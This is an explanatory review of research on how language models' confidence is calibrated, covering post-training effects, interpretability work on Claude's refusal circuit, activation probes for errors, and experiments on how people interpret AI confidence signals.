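GRPO made some confidence scores too high and others too low. In one group of trivia answers, the average confidence was 0.011, although 44% of the answers were right.

Extreme confidence scores make a cut-off hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that answered trivia questions from the model's memory and looked up documents only when confidence fell below a cut-off. With the starting model, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could adjust the cut-off to balance accuracy against the number of lookups. At a cut-off of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and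 got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

Asking a model to judge its own answer may inflate its confidence score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by a user.

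### Confidence during step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this can also affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made even pretrained models underconfident on mathematics problems. On school mathematics, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. They argue that calibration depends on the model being able to predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it cannot do on a hard problem until it has worked through the steps.

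Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured confidence before, during and after a model's reasoning. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger DeepSeek model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, using GRPO with rewards for correct final answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

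Their confidence score measures how strongly the model favours one next token over the alternatives. It is the average of −log(probability) over the 20 most probable tokens, which is high when one token takes nearly all the probability. The score does not estimate the chance of being right, so they could not compute an ECE from it directly, and their results are about discrimination.

They measured the model's confidence before it began reasoning and checked whether it was higher on problems the model went on to solve. For confidence after the reasoning, they took 256 solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

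| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The GRPO model's early confidence was usually higher on problems it would fail, so it was misleading at face value. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, the best in the column. Yet its confidence was the most useful for choosing among finished solutions. Li and colleagues found that the model had nearly the same confidence in right and wrong solutions at the start, and that the two diverged once it had committed to an approach. The distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end.

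More than half of the GRPO model's gain from filtering came from AIME 2025, a competition set with only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The poor early confidence is better established because it appeared on all four sets, including the 500-problem MATH500, where the AUROC was 0.255.

On competition problems, stopping low-confidence solutions early helped the supervised fine-tuned model more than the GRPO model. When Li and colleagues did this using only 30% of the usual number of tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for the fine-tuned model and from 21.6% to 22.9% for the GRPO model.

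The two 2026 comparisons appear to disagree about finished answers, but they tested different uses of confidence. Xie and colleagues compared answers to different questions, using a self-assessment that they had included in the training. They found that supervised fine-tuning gave the best discrimination, even on school mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.897 against 0.799 for GRPO. Li and colleagues compared many solutions to the same problem, using token probabilities from within each solution. They found that selecting the most confident solutions made the fine-tuned model less accurate, and they suggest that imitating one teacher had made its right and wrong solutions look alike. A score that is good for deciding which questions to look up may therefore not be good for choosing between solutions.

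### Raters, reward models and judges

The reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning usually learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked. If those people prefer confident wording, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the language model. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined preference data used in post-training and found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

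Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for the same bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10) confidence score to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

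Developers also use language models as judges to grade answers in benchmarks and sometimes in training. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues added phrases of certainty and doubt to answers. The judges they tested, including GPT-4o, tended to give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. A model can therefore lose points for expressing doubt even when the doubt is warranted.

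It is less clear how much these preferences worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues found that two open models gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training, while the earlier versions' scores varied more. But when they ran reinforcement learning themselves with an ordinary reward model, the ECE of stated confidence did not always rise. When the models answered without written reasoning, it rose on only two of six question sets for Llama 3 8B. It rose on five of six for Mistral 7B, but by less than 0.02 each time.

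One reason may be that stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama model got 12% of a set of school mathematics problems right when it answered directly. Its ECE was 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%.

The evidence on calibration is more recent than the evidence on preferences. Before doing any training of their own, Xie and colleagues tested five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families and found average ECEs between 0.111 and 0.256. These models are small and well behind the current frontier. The experiments that found a bias against hedging in raters, reward models and judges used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither of the 2026 comparisons retested whether that bias persists.

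## The circuit in Claude that decides whether a name is known

Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about a Michael Batkin, so this was a guess, like the invented birthdays. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

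### From a name to a refusal

A language model computes each token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually contributes to several unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces Claude's activations from 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, and the researchers labelled them by looking at texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they could map which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the reply. Because the map describes the substitute network, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by raising or lowering the same features in Claude itself.

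In the chat about Batkin, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport. A group labelled "can't answer" had a stronger effect and pushed it towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are active in texts where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt switch them on, so refusal appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears, strengthen the refusal.

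When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated features labelled "known entity" and "known answer", which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Batkin's name activated no features that could suppress that group.

The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt and suppressed the refusal. Recognising Karpathy's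 name was apparently enough for the model to answer, although it could not recall a paper he had written.

The researchers then changed the features directly:

| Question | Usual reply | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Refusal | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
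| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Refusal | Raise "known answer" | A fabricated answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" | A refusal, once the change was large enough |

Four of the five results fit the proposed circuit. The exception is the third row, where the "unknown name" features should have produced a refusal if they were sufficient. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

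### How far the finding extends

The study analyses a handful of prompts and one naturally occurring fabrication. Its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They call the examples "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They did not estimate how often such misfires cause hallucinations, and they did not test later versions of Claude.

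Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already used a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, to find internal directions in other models that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from those it cannot. These directions are patterns of activations, and by adding or subtracting them, the researchers made a model refuse questions about known entities and invent attributes for unknown ones. This suggests that name recognition influences refusal in more than one model. Determining whether it explains a particular error, such as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Kalai, would require studying that model separately.

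The "known answer" features were less active in the Karpathy case than in the Jordan case. The model's activations differed between a fact it had and a fact it lacked, but the reply began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is" and contained no hedge. If such differences are common, a developer could use them to warn the reader.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

Researchers had been looking for such signals for several years. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested P(True), a model's own estimate of how likely its proposed answer is to be true. P(True) was encouragingly well calibrated across a range of tasks, and Steyvers and colleagues later used it for short answers.

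Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. P(IK) does not depend on any particular answer, so it is closer to what Claude's "known answer" features seem to represent. It rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint. The models' ability to predict P(IK) carried over only partly to new kinds of task, and their predictions on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

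Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong. Linear probes distinguished the two groups accurately. Their accuracy rose quickly between the early and middle layers and stayed high up to the output, so the information was available before the model produced a word. The labels leave out questions with mixed results, which are probably the hardest to classify.

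A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models use their confidence, in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The models first answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each. Kumaran and colleagues took model confidence from the token probabilities and calibrated it on separate questions. For stated confidence, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

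The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, each measure helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other, so stated confidence is still related to a model's behaviour.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B along one direction, the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence answers and on 25 low-confidence ones. The unmodified model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, pushing it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from the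 abstention option to the real answers. One weakness is that the direction may include a preference for the abstention option as well as doubt about the answer, because the researchers chose the 50 examples by comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in abstaining.

GPT-4o used confidence to decide when to abstain, but its decisions were not accurate. When it could abstain by choosing a fifth option, it did so on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Per hundred questions, it gave 23 fewer wrong answers but also 34 fewer right ones. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, which encouraged abstaining, although every question had one.

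Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both its model confidence and its stated confidence better than either measure predicted the other. But the probes were no better than model confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and no written reasoning, so the results may differ for free-text answers.

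In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations governs how much uncertainty its text expresses. This direction correlated only moderately with the uncertainty they measured from the meanings of the model's answers. Developers can try to bring expressed uncertainty closer to measured uncertainty by training a model to state the uncertainty that a probe detects in its activations.

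### Wrong answers with high certainty

That remedy works only if there is some doubt to detect. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for high-certainty errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They used open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave the right one in all six attempts. They then put the same question in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

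They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

The problem was worse after post-training. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Increasing model size did not solve the problem either, since errors had about the same certainty in Gemma 2 27B as in the 9B version.

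High-certainty errors that occur by chance should fall on different questions each time. Simhi and colleagues compared the school-project prompt with another about two students taking a test. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the questions that had high-certainty errors under either prompt had them under both. The overlap between random samples of errors of the same size was about 4%.

The students' prompt contained deliberate spelling mistakes and encouraged guessing, so it was hardly neutral. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added ordinary requests for help, which human raters judged neutral. With these prompts, the pretrained models wrongly answered 4% to 11% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly six times. Between 9% and 43% of such errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Multiplying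 the ends of the two ranges gives a rate of high-certainty errors of about 0.3% to 5% on questions whose answers the models knew. These errors are therefore uncommon, but a confidence cut-off will miss them.

Even a request for accuracy could lead to a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

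Six right answers to one form of a question are weak evidence that a model knows the answer. To check the "known" label, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards those typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on "known" trivia questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the models had never answered correctly. The two groups seem to differ, although most of the errors on "known" questions remained.

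A probe on a model's activations can detect an error even when the token probabilities indicate high certainty. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of catching errors and found that methods based on certainty worked well overall but much less well on high-certainty cases. An activation probe lost little accuracy on those cases, and training it on more examples of them improved it further.

### Errors that resemble recall

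Errors that come from real associations are harder for probes to detect. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, where they argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the recalled information answers the question.

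Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, because the answer then depended heavily on the name, and "unassociated" otherwise. An invented birthplace for an obscure person would usually be unassociated.

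Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated errors were 16% of the total. For Mistral the share was 14%. The researchers then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The AUROCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
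| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The answer's probability detected associated errors no better than chance, and the best probe was only moderately useful. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since the researchers selected associated errors because they resembled recall. But they selected only on the effect of blocking the name, and the errors also resembled right answers in other ways, such as the strength of the activations at the name itself.

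Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. In the top third of the popularity categories, which were based on Wikipedia page views, Llama got 52% of the completions right, with 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated ones. Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors there, compared with about 1% in the least popular category. A user who mostly asks about famous people and places would therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be hard to detect from inside the model.

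Training the model to refuse had the same limitation. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors, about the same as the rate for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

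A confident error can therefore be a failure to report doubt, as when Claude named a paper for Karpathy although its "known answer" features were only weakly active. Better training or a probe could turn that weak activation into an uncertainty signal. In other cases, the model's probabilities and activations resemble those for a right answer, and there is little or no doubt to report. Asking the model to be candid will not help in these cases, and asking it again may produce the same error. The 9% to 43% in *HACK* and the 14% to 16% in Cheang's experiment give some idea of how common such cases are, but the figures describe different groups of errors in small open models. Nobody has measured the share for current chatbots.

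Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, since the model's own activations are not enough. This works only if the sources are accurate. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models questions with passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. The models gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their measured uncertainty stayed low. Probes on the activations detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

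## The Irvine experiments on how sure readers are of a model's answers

Someone reading a chatbot's reply cannot see the token probabilities and activations in which researchers have found signs of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested how well people can judge an answer without this information. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, compared model confidence with the judgement of people who had read only the model's explanation.

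The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant saw one model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some received multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others received trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. To produce the explanations, they gave each model the answer it had chosen and asked it to explain that answer, even if the model had assigned it a low probability.

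In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read these default explanations. Model confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 depending on the model. The participants' judgments reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do detectably better than the rest.

The participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, although the choice of questions may exaggerate this. The researchers wanted answers at every level of model confidence, so they included more low-confidence answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation, because PaLM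 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on all of MMLU (51%), and participants' ratings of its answers had the largest calibration error of the three models.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations did not reflect the models' uncertainty. Training on human preferences may favour detailed, persuasive text. Also, once an answer is part of the text, the most probable continuation may be one that supports it.

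### Length, wording and trust

In a second experiment, with the other 179 participants, the researchers instructed the model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and they made its explanation long, short or absent. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, the reply was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

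Participants rated "sure" answers highest, "somewhat sure" answers lower and "not sure" answers lowest, so they understood the hedges. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them pick out errors, since the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to model confidence. A developer who makes a model's answers longer could therefore raise users' trust without making the answers more accurate.

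Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the hedges matched model confidence. They kept only the ratings from participants who happened to have seen the appropriate wording. For GPT-3.5, that was "not sure" when model confidence was at most 0.65, "sure" when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between.

| Measure | Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
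|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC | Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC | Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE | Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE | Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Matching improved discrimination and calibration for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, still better than with the default explanations.

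The instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of some explanations. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but its long "not sure" explanation included a made-up reason for doubt, that the carts may be moving in different directions. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers instead had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 reword their default explanations. Matching the wording to model confidence again improved both measures.

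### Why the participants' own answers did not improve

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question after rating the model's answer. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2, while the models were right 52% and 47% of the time. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not raise participants' accuracy.

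A warning that an answer is doubtful does not identify a better one. Suppose a calibrated model gives option C a 46% chance of being right, which leaves an average of 18% for each of the other three options. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose C, even though it is more likely wrong than right. Switching makes sense only if the reader knows enough to find an option with a better than 46% chance.

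When participants rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time. A random choice among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so the participants had some knowledge. But they needed to be right more than 39% of the time to gain from switching.

The participants also could not abstain, and the experiment did not test what they would do with a search engine. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer, provided that they do so. Several lawyers filed invented citations without looking them up.

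### Whether a warning leads people to check

Steyvers and colleagues argue that matching a model's language to its confidence would help people use it more responsibly. The opposing concern is that users will ignore an uncertainty signal or rely on it instead of checking the answer. Experiments in which people could act on the signal give some support to both views.

The best evidence that hedging helps comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional search engine built on a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants accepted fewer of the system's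 wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

A similar experiment with numerical scores found no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The participants all had experience with language models but no medical occupation. They could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the other three saw different kinds:

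- one percentage for the whole answer
- a percentage for each step of the argument, in a diagram of the claims for and against the answer
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Scores shown | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
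| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Word-level highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Scores for the whole answer and for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively, but did not significantly change agreement. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. In this study, unlike at Irvine, anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically had the right one, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain this result.

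Step-level scores also reduced outside checking. Participants who saw them opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a form of verification. Of the 48 people in the step-level group, 12 checked nothing, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group.

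These results need to be replicated before anyone designs a product around them. The study compared three displays with the baseline on ten measures of behaviour and confidence, so one or two differences would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The displays also differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model stated the other scores in text. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing, so some red words may have marked uncertain wording rather than a doubtful fact.

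Showing people a model's stated confidence can make them more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The main sample had 1,161 people. Among those who saw only the answer, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and average confidence rose from 67% to 78%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Their final confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 9 points in the other group.

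Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *When Should I Trust This?* that people largely ignore confidence labels. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The reply was right or wrong, and most versions had an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. The confidence level accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

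The type of indicator also had a small effect on trust, which disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the reply was right. That is unsurprising, since readers then no longer needed a warning. The small effect before the reveal is better evidence that people paid little attention to the indicator, but participants saw only one reply and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study it.

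In a separate survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it provided.

### What people take "very likely" to mean

Even attentive readers may misunderstand a confidence signal. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "verified"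 has less reason to check the answer than someone who expects 15 errors in a hundred answers.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the study that found raters biased against hedging, also measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". Reliance also differed between phrases that seem almost interchangeable, from 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" to 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's".

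A model's use of such phrases may also differ from a reader's. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected earlier studies of the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions. They then had models use these expressions in their answers and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether an answer was right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were:

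| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "confident" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

If these values are right, a reader would trust "very likely" far too much. "I think" was also a slightly better sign of a correct answer than "almost certain". On a set of school mathematics problems, scoring GPT-4o's phrases by their human meanings gave an AUROC of 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones. Using values fitted to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

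The fitted values measure how the phrases correlated with right and wrong answers, not how GPT-4o would interpret "very likely" in someone else's sentence. Some values are also hard to believe, such as the zero for "likely", which suggests that the phrase was rare in the data. Duan and colleagues used only 300 training questions from each set. The table is therefore not a safe guide to what GPT-4o means by each phrase, but it does show that developers cannot assume a model's hedges carry their ordinary meaning.

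### Learning to correct a biased signal

People who use a model often might learn to correct for its habits. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots and then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence percentage. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

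The researchers generated the percentages in four ways and assigned each participant to one. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's estimate of the probability that it is right, then

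ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. In the group that saw inflated confidence, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* rose from about 0.55 to about 2.8. At the start, a participant with these average values would have read a stated 60% as a 70% chance that the AI was right. By the end, they would have read a stated 60% as about 32% and a stated 90% as about 99%.

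Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each other group. They had mostly stopped responding to the percentage without learning to read it backwards. Phrases like GPT-4o's "almost certain" and "I think" may also be hard for readers to learn, if their order really differs from the ordinary one.

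The task was also easier than judging a chatbot. Except in the reversed version, nearly every right answer had a higher confidence than nearly every wrong one, and someone who knew the best cut-off could have been right 97% of the time. With practice, people can learn to adjust for a percentage that is consistently too high, but they can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones using a percentage that doesn't differ between them. Chatbot users also seldom find out immediately whether an answer was right, and may never find out.

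Other evidence suggests that miscalibration is easy to miss. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which only 26% of the people who saw an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The misuse rate, which measures how often people follow wrong advice, was 41% for the overconfident AI and 28% for a well-calibrated one.

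### When hedges do harm

The disagreement over whether uncertainty signals help may depend largely on how well the signals pick out errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by giving people hedges of different quality. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, picks it out and places it. The person cannot see the board, so they rely on the model's messages. In the recordings, GPT-4.1 often repeated the person's vague description without expressing doubt.

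The researchers showed these moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each one. One group saw the original messages, and another saw a version with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the precise description with hedges added to some moves. For the first of these, the researchers used the correct solution to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. For the second, they had GPT-4.1 assign a probability to every available piece and added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. A fifth group saw the original messages and the board itself.

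| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, hedges from the model's probabilities | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

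With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Hedges on known errors helped them about as much as seeing the board. But hedges based on the model's own probabilities were worse than the description alone, because they led people to reject more right moves than wrong ones. People responded to both kinds of hedge.

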